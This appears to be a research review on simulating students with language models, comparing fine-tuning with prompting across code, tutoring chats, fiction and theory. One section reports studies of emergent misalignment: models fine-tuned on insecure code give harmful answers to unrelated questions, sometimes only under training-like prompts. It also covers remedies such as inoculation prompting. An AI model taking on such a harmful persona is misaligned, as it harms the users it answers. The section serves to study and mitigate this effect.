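A model that learns to make students' mistakes may also become less accurate in general. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna, an older chatbot, on the student's side of 648 biology tutoring dialogues, then tested it on questions from other subjects.

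| Vicuna 7B | Original | Trained as the student | Trained as the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC) | 53.2% | 40.6% | 52.1% |
| Questions that invite common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | 50.3% | 36.9% | 52.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.0% | 50.8% | 51.3% |

Training on the tutor's side of the same dialogues did not cause these losses, so they come from what the students said, not from fine-tuning in general. When Sonkar and colleagues put special markers around each student reply in the training data, the model recovered some of its accuracy, reaching 45.5% on the science questions and 44.8% on the false beliefs.

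This matters most if one model has to play both student and tutor. Sonkar and colleagues favour such a model because they assume that a single student model can't hold contradictory rules, and students' misconceptions contradict one another. The later algebra experiments cast doubt on that assumption. With enough examples, a model learned ten misconceptions, several of them incompatible, while its accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%.

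A more serious worry is that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues observed this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw nobody had asked for. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger relative of the models that several teams have used to simulate students.

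Betley and colleagues included two controls, secure code and insecure code with a harmless educational purpose. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither had the same effect, so the apparent reason for the flaws seems to matter as well as the flaws themselves.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that fine-tuning strengthened a pattern in the model's activations linked to morally dubious characters. Amplifying this pattern in the original GPT-4o made its answers more harmful, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made their answers less harmful. Training on code that harms its user apparently makes the model more like a character who would write such code. If this is right, training on beginners' code should be less dangerous, because its faults have an innocent explanation.

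Wang and colleagues also ran the closest test to ordinary human mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure functions from real projects and people's wrong answers to maths questions, as well as on good examples of both. Some of the models began to ramble, and some of the rambling answers counted as misaligned. Once the team excluded models that rambled too often, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned, whichever dataset the models were trained on. Training on flawed data gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than training on good data, and the pattern linked to dubious characters was not very active.

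This is fairly reassuring, but the datasets did not include beginners' homework. The result also depended on the starting model. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave some harmful answers, and fine-tuning it on even harmless human data made it give more.

The prompt used in training may provide some protection against misalignment from flawed code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an added instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error but that the model is otherwise helpful and honest. When tested without the instruction, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained without it. A similar instruction that didn't mention errors had no such benefit. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flaws less surprising, so training changes the model's general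 behaviour less.

A prompt that says the author is a novice student might work in the same way, since it also explains the errors, but this is only an inference. Training on harmless content can still cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues also caused some by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, though training it to express popular tastes did not.

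The protection may also fail when a prompt resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Afterwards, only 0.1% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but a prompt similar to the original coding prompts still produced some misaligned answers. A simulated student always receives prompts like those in its training data, so a safety test with ordinary chatbot questions could miss the problem.

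The size of the effect varies widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early can let a model learn the task without becoming misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the model, the data and the judge, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. Training on ordinary human writing can also reduce truthfulness. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), Reddit posts reduced it about as much as Moltbook posts did.

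Apparently nobody has yet tested whether ordinary beginners' errors cause emergent misalignment. The studies of student code measured how closely the models' programs resembled students' work, but not how the models answered unrelated questions. A proper test would fine-tune the same model separately on failed submissions and on successful ones by the same students, with and without a prompt that identifies the author as a beginner. It would then put unrelated questions to each resulting model, with and without that prompt, and separately measure any loss of general ability.

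## Does the same contrast appear outside code?

The same contrast mostly appears outside code. Fine-tuned models resemble people more closely than prompted ones do in tutoring chats, fiction and messages to chatbots. But the gap varies a great deal. It nearly disappears in one test on school maths, and ordinary readers rate a prompted model's prose above that of trained human writers.

### Short replies in a conversation

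Scarlatos and colleagues used about 2,000 online chats in which a tutor helps a British pupil with a multiple-choice maths question. They gave each model the real chat up to the tutor's latest message and had it write the pupil's reply. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,147 of the chats and compared it with larger OpenAI models that they only prompted.

In the basic prompt, the team told GPT-4.1 to behave like a real student and gave it a few simple guidelines. Other versions added a personality profile or a similar chat from the training data. The team also told GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, how they would score its replies. The most helpful prompt included a summary of the chat the model had to continue, including the student's errors.

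| Model | Same kind of reply | Same correctness | Same error | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, basic prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% | 0.165 |
| GPT-4.1, personality profile | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% | 0.177 |
| GPT-4.1, example chat | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 mini, scoring criteria | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% | 0.217 |
| GPT-4.1, summary of the real chat | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% | 0.211 |
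| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% | 0.321 |
| The same with preference training | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% | 0.321 |

The kinds of reply include answering a maths question, asking for information and acknowledging what the tutor said. "Same correctness" is the share of the tutor's questions that the model and the pupil either both got right or both got wrong. "Same error" covers only the questions the pupil got wrong.

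Without the summary, the prompted models did better on correctness alone. Scarlatos and colleagues explain that both these models and the pupils mostly gave correct answers. A model can therefore score fairly well on this measure without predicting anything about a particular pupil. When a pupil was wrong, the prompted models made the same mistake at most 3.2% of the time. The fine-tuned models did so 5% to 7% of the time, which is better but still poor.

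The summary raised that figure to 18.7%, so the problem was partly that the ordinary prompts contained too little about the pupil. But the summary hardly changed the kind of reply or the wording, so GPT-4.1 still didn't write like the pupil, even with rough information about what the pupil would get wrong.

Three people who had taught or tutored maths checked some of the replies and rated the preference-trained model's wording as closest to the real pupils' (0.54 out of 1, against 0.32 for the basic prompt and 0.41 for the summary). In their judgement, the basic prompt also lost its lead on correctness (61% against 64%), possibly because its replies were sometimes too wordy to count as answers.

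The pupils averaged 4.1 words per message. GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 when given an example chat, and the preference-trained model averaged 2.3. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", a fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

The fine-tuned models also varied less than real pupils. They rarely made typos, and they wrote in much the same way for every pupil, although some real pupils were talkative and others sounded helpless throughout. The sampling probably contributed, because the team ran these models at temperature zero, and the most likely reply in these chats is short.

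The gap was larger in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The model receives a general description of what the user wants and writes the messages one at a time.

The competing prompts told the model to spread its request over several messages, avoid being wordy and make occasional typos, and the team kept the version that best predicted real messages. Even so, GPT-4o's opening messages scored 74.4% on a measure of variety in wording, compared with 94.0% for real users and 94.6% for the fine-tuned model.

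Naous and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, the fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 7.4 on the users' messages. The perplexity was 36.3 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and 40.9 for the base version.

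The base version's result is a rough substitute for the control missing from the studies of student code. Removing post-training did not by itself make the model better at predicting what people write, though the comparison may be unfair to the base version, which had not been trained on the chat format. Fine-tuning worked better when it started from the base version, so post-training seems to leave something that further training has to undo.

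The team then had simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with coding and maths problems. GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time with a prompted user and 57.4% with the fine-tuned one. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. That is plausible, but a simulated user who explained the problem badly would also lower the success rate. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test with real users on the same problems.

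### Predicting one person's choices

It is easier to check whether a model has predicted a particular person in chess than in conversation, where people have much more freedom in wording. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built separate simulators for 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths pupils. For each subject, they first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the pooled records of 100 or 200 people, then continued training on one person's own records (1,000 per chess player, 73 per English learner and 153 per maths pupil).

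The team compared the simulators with GPT-5.4 prompted with a profile of the person. A maths pupil's profile gave their overall accuracy, their accuracy on each skill and their recent answers. An English learner's profile included their nationality, level and most common types of error.

| Task | What counts as a match | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | A simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
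| Chess | The move the player made | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.454 (Maia2) |
| English essays | A similar rate and mix of errors | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.513 (prompted Qwen3-4B) |
| Maths | The option the pupil's answer matches | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.706 (always correct) |

The fine-tuned model scored 0.28 higher than GPT-5.4 on the chess task, but its prompt included information that GPT-5.4's did not. It listed the most likely moves, with their probabilities, according to Maia2, an older program that predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating. Copying Maia2's top move every time would score about 0.454, so the list could account for as much as 0.22 of the gap.

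The remaining improvement over Maia2, about 0.06, is better evidence that the model learned something about individuals. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which three players made three different moves. Maia2 predicted the same move for all three, while the fine-tuned simulators predicted each player's move correctly. Over all the positions, though, the simulators were wrong nearly half the time.

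For the essays, a grammar checker counted seven types of error per 100 words. The similarity between two rates a and b is

1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

If a learner makes 8 errors per 100 words and the model makes 6, the similarity is 0.75. Half of the final score comes from the similarity in total error rate and half from the average similarity across seven error types. An error type that appears in neither essay counts as a perfect match, so a flawless essay would score 0.29 against a learner who made only three of the seven types of error. On this scale, an improvement from 0.514 to 0.562 is modest. Unlike in chess, the prompts were identical, so the difference can't come from extra information in the prompt.

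The maths result is the weakest. Each question offered the pupil's real answer and, in nearly every case, the three most common answers by other pupils. The pupils had answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, so a rule that always chose the correct answer would have beaten both models. GPT-5.4 could presumably solve most of these school problems. If so, its score of 0.612 suggests that it often predicted mistakes on questions the pupils had got right. The third-grade predictions by Jiang and colleagues had the same problem.

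Fine-tuning helped more when the starting model was weak. Qwen3-4B scored 0.492 in maths with prompting alone, and fine-tuning raised that by 0.146. Prompting a much larger model gave most of the same improvement.

### Responding to help

Yang and colleagues also tested how the simulators revised their answers after a tutor's comment. Each test began with a real mistake, followed by a hint or explanation. The fine-tuned simulators reached the correct answer 91% of the time in chess and 92% in maths, compared with 72% and 71% for GPT-5.4. In English, they corrected 64% of the errors, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

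These figures don't show that the simulators learn as people do. The records of chess games and maths answers contain no tutoring, so language models wrote the comments, and nobody knows how the real players and pupils would have responded. In all three subjects, the team trained and tested the models on the correct answer, not on what the person did next, so a simulator that followed every comment would get a perfect score. Do and colleagues, by contrast, considered a simulated pupil unrealistic if it corrected its answers indiscriminately.

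Some of the chess hints were questions that didn't name the right move. After these hints, the fine-tuned simulators still found the chess engine's preferred move 76% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4. An average club player might well do worse than either, so the simulators' higher score on this test could be a case of over-competence bias.

The team used one simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding the tutor when its advice led the simulated player to a better move. Competitive players found no seriously misleading error in 90.5% of this tutor's comments, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player and 75.7% for one without this training. But the first tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, so the better advice may have come from those additions rather than from a more realistic player.

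### Comments on other people's bugs

Fine-tuning on human writing can make a model more accurate than the people who wrote it. In *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025) asked students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland to act as tutors and comment on faulty programs. In one exercise, similar to `mean_positive`, the program had to sum the positive values in a list. One faulty version added each value's position instead of the value. The students saw a corrected version of the program before writing their comments.

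The team fine-tuned two small models on 1,903 of these comments and also tried two prompts without fine-tuning. The basic prompt only asked for feedback. The detailed prompt asked for a friendly hint about one bug, in one or two sentences that didn't include code or give away the answer.

| Source of the comment | Correct | Average words | Suggests a fix | Names variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 77.3% | 46.1 | 46.0% | 36.3% |
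| GPT-4 Turbo, basic prompt | 81.7% | 411.3 | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed prompt | 96.7% | 35.6 | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, basic prompt | 56.7% | 256.3 | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, detailed prompt | 71.7% | 27.8 | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 86.7% | 47.7 | 71.7% | 40.0% |
| Fine-tuned Phi-3 | 88.3% | 68.0 | 98.3% | 60.0% |

The fine-tuned Llama came closest to the students in length and in how often it named variables. It suggested fixes more often than the students did, while the detailed prompts led to fixes far less often, as their instructions required. Neither prompt asked the model to write like a student, so the experiment didn't test how well such a prompt would work. A user could easily ask for about 45 words and a suggested fix in half of the comments.

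GPT-4 Turbo's 96.7% with the detailed prompt is probably the best result in the table for a tutor, but a score near 77% would be better for a simulated student. Both fine-tuned models scored above that. Pădurean and colleagues suggest that the models became more familiar with the exercises and that shorter comments leave less room for mistakes.

The small number of programs may also have helped. The training comments were all about the same 30 faulty programs that the team used in the test, with about 63 comments on each. Correct comments on a bug tend to be similar, while mistaken ones can be wrong in many ways, so a model that writes the most typical comment will be right more often than the average student. This is an inference, but it would explain how training on imperfect human answers can remove some of their mistakes.

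### Imitating writers

In fiction, the result depends on the reader. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people and models imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The people came from leading American creative writing programmes.

The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the people, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage's content. The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works.

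Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage, calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Share choosing the AI passage | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
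| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

(The study's odds ratios look more dramatic because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. The figure of 8.16 for trained writers' judgements of style therefore corresponds to odds of √8.16, or about 2.9 to 1.)

General readers saw no difference in style between the prompted models and the human imitators, and they thought the models wrote better. The trained writers strongly disagreed on both points, and only fine-tuning changed their minds. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers in a similar experiment, where lay readers also preferred the AI writing.

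The AI detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés helped identify the prompted passages. They accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's detector score and the trained writers' choices, but almost none of it after fine-tuning.

As with student code, the fine-tuned models had much more to learn from. Judging by the training costs, even the smallest collection of an author's works held nearly a million tokens, while the prompt contained 20 excerpts. The prompted results also combine three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from one model and 30 authors. Still, a prompt with 20 excerpts and an expert description is far richer than "act as a novice student", and its output didn't satisfy the trained writers.

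Famous authors may be easier to imitate than unknown ones, because models have already seen a lot of their writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well prompted models imitate 400 less famous writers of news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. The model received a summary of a real text and five other texts by the same person, and had to write the text in that person's style. The study did not include fine-tuned models.

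The researchers trained classifiers to judge whether the same person had written two texts, then applied them to the model's version and the original. They also ran the model's version through GPTZero, an AI detector. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results are typical on the authorship test and relatively good on GPTZero.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Same author, no examples | Same author, five examples | Judged human, five examples |
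|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9% | 97.4% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 86.0% | 96.4% | 54.3% |
| Forum posts | 53.3% | 65.9% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The prompt seems to work very well for news, but the score was almost as high without any examples of the person's writing. The summary set the topic, and journalists tend to keep to their own subjects, so the classifier could often match the texts by content. In blogs, where personal style varies more, the model's text seldom passed as the author's. Giving the models up to ten examples made little difference.

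The choice of examples sometimes mattered much more than the number. When Wang and colleagues selected examples of about the same length as the target text, the share of forum posts that GPTZero classified as human rose from 11% to 52%, averaged over three models. For blogs it rose from 9% to 28%, but for news and emails it fell. The change also made the forum posts less similar to the author being imitated, on the study's measure of style, even though more of them passed as human.

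### When a prompt is good enough

Prompting works best when most people would do roughly the same thing, as in the tutoring chats, where most of the pupils' answers were correct. A prompt may be enough to produce a typical answer, but it usually won't reproduce the spread of answers in a class, especially since post-training tends to narrow a model's output.

How much of the output the judge sees also matters. Suppose a habit, such as formal punctuation, appears in 60% of a model's messages and 40% of people's. A judge who guesses from this habit alone will be right 60% of the time after seeing one message. With 25 independent messages from the same source, a judge who checks whether most of them show the habit will be right about 85% of the time. A habit that nobody notices in a single reply can become obvious over a long conversation, and a statistical comparison of thousands of replies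 will detect even smaller differences.

This may be one reason why the judges in Keramati and colleagues' study took most of Claude's faulty programs for human work, although the mix of errors across all the programs clearly differed from the students'. But the amount of text isn't the only factor, because Pangram and the general readers in the fiction study judged passages of the same length, and only Pangram reliably recognised the prompted ones. The trained writers were also much harder to please than the general readers, so a prompt that convinces one audience may fail with a more experienced one.

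There is less evidence on long interactions. In the tutoring study, every method did worst near the start of a chat, when the model had little context, and the prompted models were affected most. Later replies were easier because the model had more of the real pupil's messages to work from, but a simulator continuing from its own messages wouldn't have that help. The simulated conversations by Naous and colleagues ran for several turns, but the reported success rates are for the assistant, with no equivalent rates from real users. How quickly a prompted or fine-tuned imitation drifts from the person over a long exchange has still largely not been measured, either in conversation or in code.

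## Is there behaviour that no prompt can elicit?

Nobody has found a pattern in beginners' code and proved that no prompt can elicit it. Experiments can't provide that proof because they test only a limited number of prompts. Some theorems establish limits on prompting, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold when a large language model imitates students.

The claim that prompting can't produce some human pattern could mean any of four things:

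- No prompt of any length works.
- No prompt of a practical length works.
- No description in words works, though examples might.
- The prompts that researchers have tried so far did not work.

The studies of student code directly support only the claim about the prompts tried so far. Failures across many varied and carefully optimised prompts would also be evidence that no prompt of a practical length works, but most of the reported failures come from short persona prompts or a handful of examples. The conclusion by Niousha and colleagues is closest to the claim about practical length, but the word "easily" makes it weaker.

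The claim that no prompt of any length can elicit a behaviour is false for a single program, since a user can paste in the program and ask the model to repeat it. A user could also reproduce a whole class by putting 200 real submissions in the prompt, having a computer pick a number at random, and asking the model to copy the submission with that number. This would be useless as a simulation, but it shows that the claim only makes sense for students or exercises that the prompt doesn't cover.

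### Prompting as evidence about the author

In training, a language model processes text by many kinds of author, usually without a label saying which kind. To predict the next token well, it has to infer the author from the text so far. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat prompting as a way of supplying evidence for this inference. An ideal predictor would calculate

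P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | author, text) × P(author | text)

summed over all the kinds of author it has learned. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged but shifts the probabilities of the authors.

Suppose programmers are either novices or experts, and the odds that a program comes from a novice start at 1 to 1,000. A novice is ten times as likely as an expert to write each novice-like line, such as `for i in range(len(nums)):`. By Bayes' rule, each such line multiplies the odds by ten. Now suppose post-training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 1 billion.

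| Novice-like lines in the prompt | Odds of a novice, before post-training | Odds of a novice, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 9 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 11 | 100,000,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

Before post-training, three lines give even odds of a novice, and five make a novice much more likely than not. After post-training, it takes nine lines to reach even odds. On this view, post-training makes the novice harder to elicit but doesn't remove it, and a prompt may fail only because it contains too little evidence.

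Evidence can also lower the odds. An expert-like line divides them by ten, and a formal exercise text or a system prompt that mentions a helpful assistant might do the same. When a model continues from its own output, one polished line could therefore make the next line more likely to be polished.

The example is a best case, because it treats every line as independent evidence. Once a beginner has left out the spaces around one equals sign, a second omission adds little. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with the formula

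log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly further examples lose value. If α is 0, every example counts fully, as in the table. Suppose instead that α is 0.5 and the first line still multiplies the odds by ten. The number of lines needed for even odds then rises from 3 to 9 before post-training, and from 9 to 81 afterwards.

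### How well this view fits real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled the prompt with up to 128 answers from someone with a particular outlook, such as the belief that life has no meaning, and then asked the model whether it would say a statement expressing that outlook. As the number of answers in the prompt grew, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. They also shifted the model's activations directly. Across both methods, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

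*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama model. Post-training had lowered the probability of several unwanted behaviours before any examples were given, but with enough examples, that probability became high in both versions. Apparently, post-training had not removed the model's knowledge of the behaviours. If beginners' mistakes work the same way, examples should be able to bring them back.

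However, the models in both studies mostly gave short answers, and a program gives them many more opportunities to return to polished code. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on small models trained with artificial data, heavier post-training also damaged the knowledge. The Bayesian formula's fit doesn't prove that language models work this way, because an ordinary S-shaped curve fits about as well. Across seven real models, the formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for the curve.

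The formula used by Arora and colleagues also implies a ceiling. In a simple form, the probability of another novice-like line after n of them is

(ρ₁p₁ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ₂p₂ⁿ⁺¹) / (ρ₁p₁ⁿ + ρ₂p₂ⁿ)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the starting probabilities of a novice and an expert, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each writes such a line. If p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.05 and the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the result is 5% with no examples, 27.5% after three and 49.6% after five. It never exceeds 50%, because that is how often the model's idea of a novice writes such a line.

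If real beginners do so 70% of the time, more evidence that the author is a novice won't close the gap. Fine-tuning could close it by changing p₁. A prompt might also close the gap if the model has learned several kinds of novice and the examples favour the right one.

Genewein and colleagues state that prompting may fail if the task requires behaviour substantially different from anything in the training data. That data presumably includes beginners' programs, for example in forum questions. Complete records of a student's successive failed submissions are probably much rarer, which is one reason gradual progress could be harder to elicit than a single faulty program.

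### Why one prompt may not hold a whole class

Even if a model knows every kind of student in a class, a fixed prompt may be unable to keep them all in play, because a long prompt tends to settle on one kind of author. Genewein and colleagues demonstrated this with coin flips. They trained small neural networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias, so that the networks learned to estimate a coin's bias from its earlier flips. An ideal predictor in this setting estimates the probability of heads as

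(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

The team then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. In theory, a long enough prompt of ordinary flips can do this. With 20 heads in 100 flips, the estimate is 21/102, or 20.6%. With only six flips, the nearest estimates are 12.5% and 25%, and no sequence of six flips was good enough in the experiment. The team succeeded with a soft prompt of the same length, which replaces text with a sequence of numbers that training can set freely.

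Next, the team generated each whole sequence with one of two equally likely coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. No prompt produced the best possible predictions, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Changing all the weights did, and so did LoRA on the transformer, the type of network used in language models.

Suppose half the students in a class solve 20% of exercises and the other half solve 80%. Given a prompt with 50 passes and 50 failures, the ideal coin predictor assigns every new student a 50% chance of passing an exercise.

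| Ten exercises per student | Real class | Simulated with one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average number solved | 5 | 5 |
| Typical student | Solves about 2 or about 8 | Solves about 5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The simulated average is right, but the simulation no longer shows the two groups. More examples from the mixed class would make this worse, because they would move the predictor's estimate for every student even closer to a 50% pass rate.

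A different prompt for each student avoids the problem. Half of the prompts would contain a strong student's record and half a weak student's, so each simulation would imitate one kind of student and the full set would include both. No study has tested whether this restores the full spread of student code. But in the first ParaStudent study, including one earlier program by each student made prompted Qwen's style noticeably more varied.

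The coin result also doesn't transfer directly to language models. The networks were trained only on sequences that each came from one coin, whereas language models are also trained on surveys, class discussions and other texts with many contributors. Genewein and colleagues show that a suitably trained predictor can reproduce a mixture from a long enough series of samples, or even from a short prompt that works as a program. A user could tell a chatbot to choose a strong or a weak student at random before writing. But, as with the types of error, it would be safer to make the random choice by computer.

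### What a prompt can change inside the model

A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation at the current position. Each attention head gives every token a share, and the shares add up to 1. As Petrov, Torr and Bibi showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), text placed in front can take some of this attention but can't change how the head divides the rest. For each later token,

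new share = old share × (1 − share taken by the prompt)

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to `count` and 30% to `len`. If a prompt takes half of the attention, the shares become 30% and 15%, and the ratio stays two to one. The prompt also adds to the head's output, in a direction that doesn't depend on the later text. Fine-tuning can change the ratio, because it can change the weights that determine the shares.

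Petrov and colleagues tested the implications of this on small transformers using prefix-tuning, which optimises freely chosen numbers at every layer. Prefix-tuning is at least as powerful as a text prompt in the same position, so such a prompt can't do anything that prefix-tuning can't.

| What the model had learned | New task | Prefix-tuning | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% | 85% |
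| Two kinds of sorting, adding 1, adding 2 | One of the four on demand | 90–98% | High for all four |
| The same four tasks | Sorting in ascending order, then adding 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| The same four tasks | Counting how often each number occurs | 0–1% | 92% |

Without a prefix, the model trained on four tasks performed one of them roughly at random. A prefix could select a task, and in a larger model it could combine two, but it couldn't teach the model to count. The 92% comes from a LoRA with exactly as many trainable parameters as the prefix, so the size of the prefix doesn't explain the failure.

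Much of student simulation is probably more like selecting a task the model already knows than learning a new one. A model that can continue forum posts by beginners already has the attention patterns it needs to write `return total/len(nums)`. Following how a particular student revises a program might require something new, but we can't tell from the sorting experiments.

The theorem also applies strictly only within one layer. The prompt changes that layer's output, which can change attention in the next layer, and large models have many layers. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their results may not apply to prompt text placed after the user's input. They expect prompting to remain weaker than fine-tuning in deeper models, but leave open how far the limits apply to large models trained on real text.

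Prompting with examples and fine-tuning may not be entirely different. *Learning without training* (2025) calculates the temporary change in weights that would have the same effect as a set of examples in the prompt. In its test on a small prediction task, these changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and both reduced the error in similar ways. If something similar happens with student programs, examples could refine the model's idea of a novice as well as select it.

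### Theorems that say prompts can do almost anything

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one fixed-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a transformer that can imitate any neural network from a certain class, using a prompt whose length depends on the complexity of that network's weights. In both cases the prompt works as a program that the transformer runs. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* extends the idea by combining simple prompts into more complex ones.

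These theorems show that some transformer can do this, usually one the researchers designed for the purpose. They don't show that Qwen or GPT-5 can.

Other results apply to more ordinary transformers but assume more powerful prompts. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), by the same team that found the attention limit, proves that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function when given a suitable prefix. To approximate any function from one sequence to another, the transformer's depth has to grow in proportion to the sequence's length. But a prefix can contain any numbers, whereas a chatbot user can only supply text.

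*Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) goes further and shows that even a transformer with random weights can almost certainly simulate any transformer from a given class, if one can freely choose how it represents its input. The representation's required width grows with Hᴸ, where H is the number of attention heads per layer and L is the number of layers. With 8 heads and 4 layers, Hᴸ is already 4,096. Choosing such a representation is closer to writing a new model than to writing a prompt, because nearly all of the simulated model's behaviour comes from the representation.

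The assumptions matter even when the prompt is made of freely chosen numbers. According to *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), no such soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer with fixed weights memorise certain datasets, in which two examples share a token that ties their outputs together. This doesn't contradict the theorems that a suitably built model can do nearly anything with the right prompt, because a given model may not be built that way.

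### Text prompts of a realistic length

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study text prompts for a transformer with fixed weights, which is the closest match to ordinary prompting. They ask whether one prompt can make the model give a required answer to every question in a set. They limit the prompt's length to a polynomial in the length of the answers, such as the square or cube of that length, because longer prompts quickly become impractical.

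They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with such prompts. One reason is that there are too few prompts. Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, and each question and answer is one token long. There are 27 ways to assign answers to the three questions, but only three one-token prompts.

Yu and colleagues show that when an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average penalty per token. It can strongly affect the beginning of the answer, but its influence fades as the answer grows. This would fit a persona that disappears over a long conversation, although a beginner's program is usually short.

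Very long prompts have the opposite problem. If the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. If a prompt contains thousands of student programs, the exercise might therefore have little effect on the model's answer. Yu and colleagues show that making the prompt's length proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least for some transformers and tasks.

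None of this establishes the prompt length at which prompting stops working for a real model. Chatbots routinely answer short questions about long documents, so a prompt must often have to be very long before it drowns out the question. The impossibility result also covers every possible set of answers, including arbitrary ones. Students' programs are much more regular, and a model that has learned many of the regularities needs far less information from the prompt.

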